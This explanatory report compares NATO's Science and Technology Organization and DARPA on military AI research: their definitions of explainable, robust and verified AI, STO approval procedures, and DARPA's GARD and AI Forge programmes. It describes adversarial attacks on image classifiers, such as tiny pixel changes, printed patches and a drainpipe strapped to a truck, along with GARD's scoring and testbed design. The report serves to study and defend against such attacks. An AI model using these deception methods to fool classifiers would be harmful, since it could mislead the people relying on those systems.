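# Trustworthy Military AI Research at NATO and DARPA Compared

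## What are the two organisations, and what do they mean by trustworthy AI?

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in the United States both study how far armed forces can rely on machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers call such software trustworthy if users can find out why it gave an answer, an enemy cannot easily fool it, and there is good evidence that it will behave acceptably in the job at hand. The STO brings together experts already paid by employers in their own countries, while DARPA pays outside teams to do research.

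### The STO

The STO took its present form on 1 July 2012, but NATO had by then been organising joint science for sixty years. NATO STO's *70 Years of Collaborative Science and Technology* dates the start to April 1952, when the physicist Theodore von Kármán led the founding of an advisory group on aerospace research. The group was meant to let member countries exchange results and to give NATO's military committee technical advice. A separate group for defence research followed in the 1960s. NATO merged the two in the late 1990s, after the end of the Cold War had shrunk military budgets and governments wanted to stop duplicating each other's work.

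The STO reports to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, and serves the member governments and NATO's planners and commanders. Most of its research is done through its Collaborative Programme of Work. According to NATO STO's *2024 Highlights*, the programme had more than 5,000 scientists, engineers and researchers and more than 400 activities that year. The most relevant activity for this comparison is the research task group, a team of national experts that works on one agreed subject for up to three years.

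The STO does not employ these people. According to NATO STO's *STO at a Glance*, national employers fund them directly and they work on national priorities. NATO STO's *CPoW 2024* describes the model as voluntary and the countries' contributions as "in-kind donations". The exception is a maritime research centre at La Spezia in Italy, which has its own scientists and two research ships and is funded by its customers.

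### DARPA

DARPA is six years younger and was founded in response to Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* gives the agency's founding date as 7 February 1958. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) adds that the government also saw a need to fund promising ideas that would take longer to develop. DARPA still states its mission as creating and preventing "technological surprise" for US national security. It is part of the US defence department, which now also uses the name Department of War.

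DARPA is a small agency, with just over 200 government employees in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. About 100 of them were programme managers, who design programmes and choose the teams. Although it is best known for inventions, DARPA runs no laboratories. Companies, universities, nonprofit organisations and federal laboratories do the research, mostly under contract. The NATO organisation mainly convenes meetings and studies, but it owns a laboratory and a small fleet.

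DARPA is a United States agency that works for the US armed forces, and the other NATO allies have no vote on what it funds. But the United States also belongs to the STO, so an American researcher can work under a DARPA contract and serve on an STO team, and European experts can download any tool DARPA releases publicly. This report therefore partly compares an alliance with a research agency of one of its members.

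### One drone, five terms

A drone that photographs vehicles on a road can illustrate the vocabulary. Its software includes an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, in this case "truck" or "missile launcher". The two vehicles can be hard to tell apart because many launchers are mounted on trucks. Labelling an ordinary truck as a launcher puts its driver in danger, while the opposite mistake lets a launcher go undetected.

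Suppose the classifier labels 95% of trucks and 95% of launchers correctly in testing. If the drone then flies over a road with 990 trucks and 10 launchers, the classifier will flag nine or ten launchers and about 50 trucks, so roughly five in six alarms will be false. The 95% figure is correct, but an analyst who took it as the chance that any given alarm was right would be badly misled.

**Explainability** is how well a user can learn why a system gave an output and when to rely on it. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha described the goal as building systems whose decisions users can understand and "appropriately" trust. The word "appropriately" matters because a display that led analysts to accept every alarm would raise their trust but make the results worse. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) expressed the need for explainability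 through questions a user might ask of a model, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

For the drone, the usual answer to the "why" question is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the photograph that most affected the label. The analyst has some reason to take the alarm seriously if the map marks a long tube above the truck bed, and a reason to discount it if the map marks the palm trees behind the vehicle. But DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, notes that many current methods show only correlation, and warns that automated explanations may be fluent but unfaithful to what the model did. The map might mark the tube when the label actually depends on the number of wheels. One check is to edit the tube out of the photograph and see whether the label changes.

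**Robustness** is how well a system keeps working when its inputs change, whether by accident or through an adversary. Dust on the lens is an accident. An **adversarial example** is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. In the simplest mathematical version, *x* is the list of pixel values in a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, and *f*(*x*) is the label. The attacker looks for a second picture *x*′ such that

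- no pixel value in *x*′ differs from its original in *x* by more than a small amount ε, and
- *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

On the common brightness scale of 0 to 255, most people would miss a change with an ε of 8. DARPA's *GARD*, the page for a programme on defending models against deception, describes research on such imperceptible changes as the field's main focus when the programme began. An enemy on the ground seldom has access to the drone's pixels, so paint, netting or a printed patch on the vehicle's roof is a more realistic attack. The programme's researchers also released a dataset of physical patches for testing.

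**Verification** means checking that a system meets a written requirement, by proof where possible and by testing otherwise. For the drone, the requirement might be that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within ε of a given photograph. Testing alone cannot establish this because there are too many possible pictures to check one by one, so a proof has to cover them all at once. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels with three colour values each contains 120,000 numbers. With an ε of 8, each number can take up to 17 values, and the number of possible pictures has almost 148,000 digits.

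**Assurance**, the broadest of the five terms, means evidence-based grounds for confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. It covers the whole drone, its crew and the rules they follow, whereas the classifier is only a learning-enabled component, a part whose behaviour comes from data. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines "continual" assurance, which engineers give provisionally at the design stage, then monitor, update and evaluate while the system operates. This is needed because established safety practice assumes a system stops learning once it enters service, which isn't true of a drone whose makers retrain it every month.

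### How the properties come apart

It would be convenient if progress on one of these properties brought the others along. It need not, and the drone shows why.

A classifier can mislabel an object even when the explanation of its output is accurate. For example, a saliency map might correctly mark the tube every time, so that analysts understand exactly which feature the classifier relies on. An enemy who also knows this can strap a drainpipe to a farm truck and cause the classifier to mislabel it.

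A classifier can also be opaque while being robust in the narrow mathematical sense, which means that small changes to its input don't change its answer. Suppose engineers have trained a classifier until no small pixel change shifts its answers, but all the launchers in its training photographs stood on sand. It now consistently mislabels other vehicles on sand as launchers, and a crew that sees only the label and a score can't tell that it is relying on the sand.

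Verification has a similar gap. A proof about ε can be correct and still not cover fog, which can change every pixel by far more than 8. The requirement leaves out fog because nobody knows how to write "all the ways a launcher can look in bad weather" as a formula.

Assurance depends on how a system is used as well as how well it performs. A mediocre classifier may be acceptable if the drone only draws an analyst's attention to vehicles, a second sensor has to agree, and the software hands over to a person when visibility drops. If the same classifier, or even a much better one, is put on a weapon that fires without waiting, the old evidence no longer supports the new use. A commander therefore cannot decide whether to field a system from a good laboratory result on explanation or deception alone.

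### Whose definitions?

These meanings rely mainly on DARPA's programme documents, because NATO has no equivalent set. Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, reviewed the STO's AI research from 2010 to 2021 and cautioned that the activities build on national efforts and "do not rely on approved STO-wide language". Two STO reports may therefore use "robust" differently. The aims are still recognisable, as Granak and colleagues recommend that AI applications be explainable, say that people and machines working as a team need to be verified and validated together, and list resistance to manipulated inputs among the open research challenges.

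DARPA's terms have changed too. In the guide for AI Forge, DARPA prefers "interpretability" to "explainability" and extends it from single outputs to AI agents, which plan, use tools and act over many steps. The operator may then need to know why the drone turned north, ignored a second vehicle and sent its report when it did, as well as why it labelled one photograph as it did. The guide also treats "control", meaning techniques that make a system reliably carry out human intent, as a separate research area.

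### The work in order

The table sets out the main programmes and meetings this comparison draws on.

| Date | Body | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | DARPA | XAI (Explainable Artificial Intelligence) | Explaining a model's decisions to its users |
| Announced 2017 | DARPA | Assured Autonomy | Safety evidence for vehicles with learned components |
| Announced 2019 | DARPA | GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) | Defences against adversarial examples |
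| 2021 | STO | Research symposium | Military AI |
| 2024 | DARPA | AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) | Mathematical guarantees of what a model can do |
| 2025 | DARPA | SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) | Attacking military AI to find its weaknesses |
| 2025 | STO | Research symposium | Military AI |
| 2026 | DARPA | AI Forge | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness |

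The activities in the table differ in size. Granak and colleagues describe an STO symposium as a meeting of three or four days with over a hundred people attending, and much of what the speakers present began in national laboratories years before. XAI ran for four years, and DARPA formulated it in 2015, two years before the research started, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The STO's task groups do most of its sustained work, but they overlap too much to fit neatly into this table.

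AI Forge also makes the contrast between convening experts and buying research less sharp. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the launch notice of 1 June, describes a programme that the agency developed with the National Science Foundation, a civilian federal agency that funds university research. They collaborated closely with a government centre for AI standards. The programme's 15 research challenges came partly from a January workshop where eight leading AI companies, officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies and others reached a consensus. This way of choosing subjects somewhat resembles NATO's, though every agency involved was American and the plan is still to fund university teams.

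### Four measures

The comparison uses four measures: budget, method, output and influence. None of them lines up cleanly.

Budget may be the worst way to compare the two organisations, though it looks the simplest. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, which covers all its work, from biology to aircraft. The collaborative work of NATO's STO has no comparable figure because its largest cost, the experts' time, is spread across the accounts of ministries, companies and universities in many countries.

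The two organisations establish their findings differently. An STO group pools the knowledge of specialists from several countries and writes down what they can agree on, which can miss what an experiment would have caught. A DARPA programme has teams build technology and measures the results against goals the agency set, but a team can meet a goal that turns out to have little to do with war.

The two organisations' output is hard to compare because a study and a software tool have different purposes. A study may succeed by persuading a defence ministry to wait, whereas a tool fails if nobody uses it. An outsider who counts public results will also undercount NATO's. DARPA put several of its tools against deception on the open web, but Granak and colleagues explain that most of the STO reports they reviewed require a login, open to member and partner nations, and that a minority carry higher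 restrictions.

Influence matters most and is the hardest to trace. DARPA expects other organisations to put its results into use, which US officials call transition, and the Congressional Research Service lists the agency's effectiveness at this among the questions Congress may want to examine. The STO's influence is even harder to trace. An engineer who spends three years on a task group returns to a national laboratory and perhaps writes a better test requirement for the next drone, but that requirement may not mention NATO.

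## How does a NATO task group get from a proposal to a report?

A research task group begins with a form called a Technical Activity Proposal. One such form, NATO STO's *Secure Underwater Communications for Heterogeneous Network-enabled Operations* (2019), proposed a group on sending messages securely under water. The subject has little to do with AI, but machine learning groups go through the same procedure. The United Kingdom was to lead the underwater group, with a team leader from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. Work would start in July 2019 with a meeting in Paris and end in July 2022.

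### Getting approved

Governments, scientists in the STO's network and other NATO bodies can all suggest subjects. The suggestions go to the STO's scientific and technical committees, most of which are called panels and cover a broad field such as sensors or vehicles. The underwater proposal went to the Information Systems Technology panel. According to Granak and colleagues, this panel manages most of the STO's research on advanced algorithms.

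NATO STO's programme for 2024 requires an activity to have the support of at least four nations before it can start, so an engineer with an idea has to find backers in three other countries. Panels make decisions at meetings in spring and autumn. NATO STO's *AVT Briefing to Newcomers*, a set of slides from the vehicle panel archived in 2013, gave 15 August as the yearly deadline for proposals, with an extra date in February for exploratory teams.

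A panel can set up an exploratory team if it isn't sure that a subject deserves three years of work. It first asks the nations whether they would contribute people. The team usually has a year, and if the subject proves worthwhile, its members write the proposal for the full task group. NATO STO's *2022 Highlights* describe an exploratory team on sustainable aviation fuel that had 45 members from 15 nations. The team listed six topics for a group due to start in 2023. A more mature idea can skip this stage. The underwater proposal lists two workshops that the STO's maritime centre ran in 2017 and 2018, which may have served much the same purpose as an exploratory team.

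The panel has to endorse the full proposal unanimously. The 2024 programme doesn't explain who votes. According to NATO RTO's *RTO New Member Welcome Booklet* (2011), a guide from the STO's predecessor, each nation could appoint up to three members to a panel, but only one of them had a vote. Outside experts and NATO officials could take part without voting. Members were also expected to be senior enough to make commitments on the spot and find experts for the teams.

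The NATO Science and Technology Board, which consists of senior defence science officials from the member nations, gives the last approval. Its decisions must also be unanimous, but it seldom needs to discuss a proposal because it uses a silence procedure. Staff send the document round, and it passes if nobody objects within two weeks. NATO Science & Technology Board's *Establishing the Chief Scientist's Pool of Experts* (2024) shows the procedure applied to a different kind of decision. The note went out on 12 November, and the board's agreement would be assumed "unless the Secretary hears to the contrary" by 17:30 on 27 November.

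Under the 2011 rules, an objection that members couldn't settle among themselves went to the board's next executive session. The board normally held these sessions in March and September, so a badly timed objection could delay a group by about six months.

### Three years of work

Governments then find people to join the team. In June 2019, Uşak University in western Turkey received a copy of the underwater proposal, along with the name of an officer at the Turkish defence ministry whom anyone interested could contact. DIRS's *NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO)*, a Belgian guide for researchers, explains that an expert can join a team as its chair, an active member or a passive observer. A country listed on a team may therefore have a laboratory doing research for it or only someone following its work.

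Each team also has a mentor, a panel member who keeps it in touch with the panel. The underwater group's mentor was to come from Dstl, like the team leader. This makes coordination easier but gives the panel a less independent view of the group's progress.

In 2011 only the board could extend a group beyond its three years, though Granak and colleagues qualify the duration with "unless delayed". A group usually produces a technical report. According to the 2011 booklet, panels reviewed their teams' progress, while the board reviewed and endorsed the conclusions intended for higher NATO bodies. Staff in Paris then published the report, subject to security and commercial secrecy limits.

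Publication can take a while. NATO STO counted 343 ongoing activities on 1 January 2024, including some that were only waiting for final publication.

If the vehicle panel's old calendar still applied, an idea for an exploratory team submitted in August 2026 could win the panel's approval that autumn, and the team's proposal could reach the panel in autumn 2027. A task group that started straight away would finish in late 2030, more than four years after the idea was submitted, and its report would come out later still. That pace may suit research on aircraft fuel, but a report on one particular AI model would appear long after the model's makers had replaced it. Test methods, requirements and the way people work with machines are more durable subjects.

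The STO has quicker formats. A military application study takes about a year and looks for ways to use existing technology to fix a known operational problem. The pool of experts that the board considered in 2024 was meant to give NATO's leaders even faster advice. Its members would work an average of five days a year, and NATO could pay them. Governments would keep control of their experts' time, but in an urgent case the Chief Scientist's office could phone an expert first and tell the government afterwards.

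### What consensus means

In the STO's procedure, consensus means that nobody objects. Four of NATO's 32 members can run a task group without the other 28 taking part, but a single objection can hold it up at the panel and again at the board. A country with no interest in the subject has little reason to object, since it doesn't have to contribute anyone.

A nation can leave a task group more easily than it can block one. In its science and technology strategy, NATO (2025) acknowledges that the whole research effort depends on the nations' "sovereign policy and funding decisions". A government that changes its priorities can stop sending its expert. The 2011 rules required at least four nations in every team, so a group that began with the minimum would fall below it if one left.

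These rules probably favour subjects that interest several countries and embarrass none. A country that had found a serious weakness in its own targeting software might prefer not to discuss it with 31 others. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the published programme lists only the activities that went ahead. The veto hasn't kept out every sensitive subject, though. A list from the Turkish Ministry of National Defence includes IST-221, a task group on defending machine learning against adversarial attacks that runs from 2024 to 2027.

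The booklet gives no voting rule for the wording of a team's report, so members have to settle it among themselves. Many of them work for governments whose practices the report may criticise, which could easily lead to bland conclusions. The Chief Scientist's review of STO research on AI from 2010 to 2021, by Granak and colleagues, is a partial check because it summarises the conclusions of many activities.

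The review sorts the research into seven areas:

- advanced algorithms
- command, control and communications
- cooperation between people and machines
- intelligence and surveillance
- maintenance and logistics
- training and simulation
- uncrewed vehicles

Much of the work was on intelligence and surveillance. Some of the findings are so general that probably no one would dispute them. For instance, the review describes machine learning as promising for combining conflicting data from several sensors, and as a crucial part of decision support in NATO operations.

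The review found that current military processes lacked automatic ways to judge the credibility of information or detect circular reporting, in which one source's claim arrives by several routes and looks like independent confirmation. It warned that central control of uncrewed vehicles would fail in fast-changing situations where information is scarce. It also attributed AI's poor handling of context to a shortage of correctly labelled military data, which governments could reduce.

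So consensus doesn't seem to prevent criticism of how armed forces work. The review is weaker on the questions that matter most for this comparison, because it doesn't settle what kind of explanation would be good enough or how to make a model robust. That may reflect the state of the field before 2021 as much as the STO's way of working. The review also condenses more than a decade of reports into a few pages of findings, which may have made some results less precise.

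### The case for working this way

The fuel team found a problem that one country working alone might have missed. Some nations had not approved sustainable fuel for a type of aircraft that other nations had already approved to use it. Allies might therefore be unable to refuel each other's aircraft, even if each country's paperwork was in order. The same could happen with AI if, for example, two countries tested the same drone software to different standards for bad weather.

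Shared vocabulary is another benefit, and the fuel team listed clarifying the terminology as the first topic for its successor. For AI, this benefit has mostly stayed within individual groups, since the STO as a whole still lacked agreed terms in 2022. Data sharing also remains "largely limited to individual Research Task Groups", according to an STO report quoted by the NATO Association of Canada, so another group that wants to test a model on the same images may not be able to get them.

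Supporters can also argue that governments are more likely to accept a finding their own experts helped produce. This is plausible, particularly for a technical standard that several countries have to adopt at once. But a task group report isn't an agreement between governments. Even the Chief Scientist's review carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the official position of NATO or any member. An expert who signs off on a recommendation still has to persuade people at home to follow it.

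### Task groups, meetings and lectures

The STO's other activities follow a similar approval process but produce different kinds of evidence. The table combines the descriptions in the 2011 booklet, the 2022 review and the 2024 programme.

| Activity | What happens | Size and length | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research task group | Experts work together on one problem | At least four nations, up to three years | Technical report |
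| Symposium | Speakers present papers and posters to a wide audience | More than 100 people, three to four days | Proceedings |
| Specialists' meeting | Experts present and discuss work on a topic in their field | Two to three days | Proceedings |
| Workshop | Invited experts discuss a specific topic | Generally up to 30 people, two to three days | Proceedings |
| Lecture series | Specialists teach junior and mid-level scientists | Two days, normally repeated in three places | Teaching notes |

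The sizes aren't strict. The 2011 booklet gives an expected attendance of fewer than 100 people for a specialists' meeting, while Granak and colleagues put attendance at over 100.

It matters which of these activities a result comes from. A programme committee selects the papers for a symposium, but the other participants don't have to agree with them, so even excellent work by one French or Canadian laboratory is still only that laboratory's finding when it appears in the proceedings. A lecture series passes on existing knowledge. Of the activities in the table, only the task group is designed for researchers from different countries to produce something together over a long period.

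### Is the STO only "study-oriented"?

Most STO task groups deliver a report, but the rules allow them to run field trials and demonstrations as part of their work. Writers who contrast the STO with DARPA sometimes call the STO study-oriented, which describes what most task groups deliver more accurately than it describes their methods.

Several task groups have tested technology in experiments or exercises. NATO STO's highlights for 2024 describe IST-176, which studied how to connect commercial sensors and other networked devices to military command systems. In its experiments, separate systems exchanged messages successfully, and a follow-on group is continuing the work. Another group, IST-192, tested a prototype called ANTICIPE, which picks out information that commanders have said they need, in a NATO exercise that rehearsed the defence of an ally under attack. NATO STO describes it as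 the first AI-based decision aid to be tested in such an exercise. The researchers examined how far operators trusted the tool, how well they understood the situation and how heavy their mental workload was. NATO STO says the prototype sped up decisions but gives no measurements in its summary, and the technical report was still to come.

Exercise data has also been used in a hackathon, a short event at which teams work intensively on a problem. NCI Agency's *NATO hackathon* (2022) describes the event, which NATO's communications and information agency hosted in The Hague in 2021. Five teams explored classified data from Trident Juncture 2018, NATO's largest exercise in a decade. The participants came from four member countries and four NATO commands, and the agency supplied five data scientists. This was probably the hackathon of SAS-IST-162, a task group that two STO panels shared, though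 the agency's account doesn't name the group.

A university team would have had little chance of seeing that data, so the hackathon is a good example of the access NATO can offer. It is less impressive as a test. The exercise had taken place three years earlier, and the agency says the teams produced insights for future exercises but doesn't say what they were. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone compared the teams' software with the work of human analysts.

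The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), the STO's laboratory in La Spezia, is a bigger exception to the label. It was a separate undersea research body until NATO merged it with the predecessor of today's panels, after a decision at the alliance's 2010 summit (NATO's *Science and Technology Organization*, 2023). It builds prototypes and tests them at sea. In 2022 its scientists put two low-power listening stations on the seabed and operated them with two robotic submarines during exercises off Portugal, for research on detecting enemy submarines. Its AI research has included recognising targets and classifying images.

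CMRE also chooses its work differently, because it has paying customers such as Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares forces for future wars. A customer can fund a project without first finding three other nations. In this respect the centre is closer to a contract laboratory than to the panels. It studies the sea, so its trials can't fill the gap for drones over land or software in a headquarters. Outsiders see only part of the results. CMRE (2026) put its latest annual report online in April 2026 and printed a separate version with a higher security classification.

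### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, the board approved a new 2024–2030 strategy for the collaborative programme. It aims to turn ideas into military advantage more efficiently, make the programme more useful to governments, attract talented scientists and get the results used in time. The last aim is needed because the programme mainly produces reports, which may not be acted on.

The first large step was a new committee for Technology and Science Incubation, which the STO created in 2024 to begin work in 2025. The committee took over an existing quantum project, and quantum technology is one of its two themes. The other panels were already doing quantum research, with 31 activities across the programme, so part of the committee's job was to identify gaps.

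The creation of Capability Coordination Groups, which link researchers with the people who plan and develop military equipment, may matter more for AI. NATO STO's *Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air)* (2026), a job advertisement, describes an officer who will collect urgent gaps in air forces' equipment, help scientists write proposals, and comment on whether new proposals have a military use. An equipment planner who previously might not have heard of a task group until its report came out could now ask at the start for, say, a test that a ministry can put into a contract. The officer's duties are advisory, and the post was due to start only in October 2026, so it is too early to look for results.

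Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*, an AI-assisted summary of the 2026 programme, calls the restructuring the most significant change in more than two decades. It counts nine committees, while NATO's job advertisement lists eight. The approval rules may have changed less than the structure. The 2024 programme, which NATO STO published after the board approved the strategy, still required four nations and unanimous approval.

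Research security is the other recent concern. NATO (2025) made it a goal of its wider science strategy, alongside closer and more agile coordination. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together legislators from member countries, planned a report on the subject for 2026 and linked its urgency to China's support for Russia's war against Ukraine. The Allies approved the alliance's first Research Security Policy on 4 December 2026 (NATO, 2026).

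The policy applies to all of NATO's science and technology work, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO enacts first research security policy to counter foreign interference risks* (2026). It is meant to guard against unauthorised access, foreign interference and unwanted knowledge transfer, while keeping research open to international collaboration. The Science and Technology Board developed it with others in NATO's research community and the assembly's science committee.

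Common safeguards under NATO's research security policy might make a government more willing to share data on how its AI systems fail. Extra checks could also slow the appointment of experts to task groups, especially from universities with many foreign staff and partners. NATO says the policy respects national authority over research security, so a group from ten countries may still have to follow ten sets of rules.

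## How does a DARPA programme get from an idea to a result?

A DARPA programme usually starts with a programme manager who thinks a problem is worth funding research on. The agency's leaders have to approve the money, but the programme manager doesn't have to find four willing nations, as the organiser of an STO task group does. Programme managers generally serve for three to five years, which gives them a reason to move fast.

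GARD, the programme on defending models against deception, is a useful example because its call for proposals is public and unusually specific. Hava Siegelmann, a programme manager in DARPA's Information Innovation Office, ran GARD when the agency published the call in February 2019.

### Framing the problem

DARPA's call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described an arms race that the attackers were winning. Researchers would publish a defence against adversarial examples, and others would find a way past it. Adversarial training, a promising method, could protect a model against every small change of one chosen kind, but it was slow and left the model vulnerable to other kinds. For example, a drone's classifier trained to withstand faint changes across a whole photograph might still be fooled by a bright sticker on a truck's roof.

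DARPA asked for defences against broad classes of attack and for a theory of why models are vulnerable. It refused to fund "evolutionary improvements to current practices" or defences that would stop only one attack.

It also left out some subjects that matter to armed forces. Because GARD was basic research, it excluded attacks on military systems and work on military datasets. It also excluded general resistance to noise, on the grounds that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. The distinction makes sense scientifically, but a team could meet every GARD target without learning how well the drone works in fog.

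### Dividing the work and choosing the teams

DARPA split GARD into two technical areas. Several teams in the first would develop theory, defences or both. One team in the second would build the testbed, the software that runs attacks against the defences and measures the results. An organisation could apply to both areas but could win a place in only one, so no team would help evaluate its own work.

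Applicants had only about two months to prepare a full proposal. DARPA briefed potential applicants on 6 February 2019 and published the call on 12 February. Optional five-page summaries were due on 26 February and full proposals on 11 April. DARPA promised to tell everyone who sent a summary whether it was interested, but teams it discouraged could still apply. It told applicants to assume a start date of 1 December 2019, and the programme was to last 48 months.

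Scientific and technical merit counted most in selecting proposals, then the likely contribution to DARPA's mission, then how realistic the costs were. DARPA could fund all, some, one or none of the proposals. Reviewers weren't supposed to compare proposals with each other, because each team proposed different work. The defences would be compared directly later, in common tests.

Foreign organisations could take part if they complied with security and export rules. American government laboratories had to meet a stricter condition by showing that the private sector couldn't do the work. In the STO, such a laboratory may lead the team.

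### Phases and targets

GARD had three phases, each with harder tests and higher targets than the one before. DARPA scored defences with two ratios built from four measurements of a model's accuracy:

- *N*, with no attack and no defence
- *P*, under attack with no defence
- *B*, under attack with an existing defence
- *M*, under attack with the new defence

The first ratio, (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*), is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The second, (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*), is the new defence's gain relative to the existing defence's.

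Suppose the drone's classifier is right 95% of the time in normal conditions and 15% of the time under attack. An existing defence raises its accuracy under attack to 35%, and a new one raises it to 75%. The new defence recovers 60 of the 80 percentage points lost, or 0.75, which is three times the 20 points recovered by the existing defence.

| Phase | Months | What the tests add | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Gain relative to existing defence: images | Gain relative to existing defence: sound and video |
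|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–12 | One sensor at a time | Over 0.3 | Over 1.3 | Over 1.3 |
| 2 | 13–30 | Several sensors, combined attacks, attackers who can query the model | Over 0.7 | Over 2 | Over 10 |
| 3 | 31–48 | Different types of sensor together, attackers who know the model in full | Over 0.95 | Over 3 | Over 100 |

The drone's new defence would meet the Phase 2 targets for images. To pass Phase 3, it would have to raise accuracy under attack above 91%.

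The difficulty of meeting the target of 100 for sound and video depends heavily on how bad the existing defence is. A perfect defence recovers all the lost accuracy, so it can be 100 times better only if the existing one recovers no more than 1%. If the existing defence recovered 2%, a perfect defence would score 50 and miss the target. DARPA apparently assumed that the existing defences for sound and video barely worked, which was plausible in 2019. According to the call, nobody had yet published an attack or defence involving sound in the physical world.

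The scoring rule is also ambiguous. Results vary with the pictures or recordings in the test, so DARPA wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. This could mean that nine out of ten samples had to reach the target, or that only the best tenth did, which would give a commander a much less reliable defence.

Besides the two ratios, evaluators were to consider computing time, energy use and how much the attacker had to know. A defence that met its target but needed a rack of servers would be no use on a small drone. In the call, DARPA also warns that a team could score better on one simple measure, the gap between normal accuracy and defended accuracy, by choosing a weak attack.

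### Testing and reviews

A separate Government Evaluator was to design the test scenarios and run the evaluations on the testbed. DARPA didn't recruit for this role through the call. Each phase would include at least one scenario in the physical world, and the others would be digital or simulated.

The teams would meet for evaluation twice a year, less formally in the middle of a phase and more thoroughly towards its end. They also had to meet the programme manager every month by phone or video, and submit quarterly technical reports and their source code. An STO task group has a mentor from its panel, but nobody sets it numerical targets or tests its work every six months.

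The independence of the testing had limits. GARD used only published attacks, including any published during the programme. The testbed team could adapt those attacks to a scenario, but inventing new ones to advance the research was out of scope. The teams would also have ample notice of the scenarios, whereas an enemy could develop an attack in secret and use it without warning.

### What the design buys

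The most obvious benefit of DARPA's approach is speed, though its lead over NATO at the start is smaller than it first appears. DARPA allowed less than ten months between publishing the GARD call and starting the research, but that excludes the time spent developing the idea before the call. XAI, the explanation programme, needed two years of preparation. At NATO's STO, an idea that goes through an exploratory team can become a task group in a little over a year.

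DARPA saves more time once the work begins, because it pays teams to build things. A team that has promised a working defence within 12 months can't leave the hard part until the final report.

Competition was useful because nobody knew in 2019 which approach to defence would work. Funding several teams let DARPA try several ideas at once and compare them on the same pictures, under the same attacks. A task group that has to agree on a single report has less room for rival answers. Common tests also make failure easier to see, because teams that each choose their own dataset can all report success.

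DARPA can also stop funding a team partway through a programme. In the GARD call, it reserved the right to fund proposals in stages, with options to continue at the end of each phase, so it could drop a team after one year instead of paying for all four. That is harder in an alliance, where a group that disappoints one country may still be useful to another, and the money saved wouldn't return to a common budget anyway.

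It is hard to tell how much these rules improve the research, because DARPA doesn't give the same problem to a committee and to competing teams and compare the results. Its famous successes don't show how much the rules help either, because the agency also has far more money to spend on a subject than a typical task group.

### What it costs

The programme manager's judgement affects almost everything. In GARD, somebody had to decide that still images were compulsory and radar wasn't, that fog was a separate problem, and that recovered accuracy was the main thing to measure. DARPA chose the teams partly for how well they addressed the problem described in its call, and only then invited them to help shape the test scenarios. A researcher who thought the call focused on the wrong problem had little chance of winning funding to argue that.

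An STO proposal has to withstand questions from people in several countries with different equipment and concerns, and someone from Norway, for example, would probably have asked about fog.

GARD's 48 months, plus preparation time, take up roughly a programme manager's whole term. The person who frames a programme may therefore leave before the final results arrive, and a successor then has to defend targets that someone else chose.

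Short phases favour work that shows progress quickly. DARPA partly allowed for this by judging the theory teams on papers and on progress towards more general goals, such as finding out what makes a model vulnerable. Still, a university that takes on a doctoral student for five years can't be sure of funding beyond the first phase, and may prefer a safer topic than DARPA hoped for.

The fixed end date creates a different problem for software. DARPA wanted the testbed in a form other organisations could use, and expected its makers to release it as open source. The testbed team also had to maintain a library of attacks and defences, but only until the contract ended. New attacks keep appearing, and the commercial software on which a testbed depends changes every few months. Open release allows another organisation to take over the maintenance but provides no funding for it. Without a takeover,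 a testbed that was up to date in 2023 can be out of date within a few years.

STO reports can go stale too, but a report doesn't stop working when a programming library changes.

### AI Forge starts with agreement

DARPA organised its 2026 university programme, AI Forge, differently. The idea came partly from the White House, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The plan also named the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as DARPA's partners.

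At the January 2026 workshop, companies and government agencies agreed on 15 challenges, five in each of these fields. The AI control challenges are about keeping a system within the limits its operators set. DARPA frames each challenge as a broad "driving question", without numerical targets like those in the GARD call. It planned to update the list every six months.

According to NSF, a forum of universities, companies and government representatives would "fund, guide and manage" the research. Matthew Marge, the DARPA programme manager, argues that companies have the computing power and the most capable models, universities have the depth of research, and some problems need both.

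AI Forge has given a committee some of the programme manager's job, but Marge still has a prominent role. Marge's letter to universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), refers to a belief held "since the conception of this program" that academic rigour and industrial scale belong together.

### How the money reaches a university

On 1 June 2026, DARPA asked American universities to describe what they could contribute, and gave them three weeks to answer. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) describes projects that cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, with several awards annually. Each university could send only one response, and a senior administrator had to authorise it. The agency also asked whether the university had ever signed a subcontract within 30 days, since a slow legal department could use up much of a one-year project.

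DARPA received nearly 130 responses. A company called GovSignals runs the programme's online platform, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions. It also explains the route to an award:

1. Riverside Research, which administers the process, sends the call to the forum's university members.
2. Each university may submit one five-page summary, on one challenge.
3. A Governing Council chooses which teams will present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
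4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates their contracts.
5. The winners work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council.

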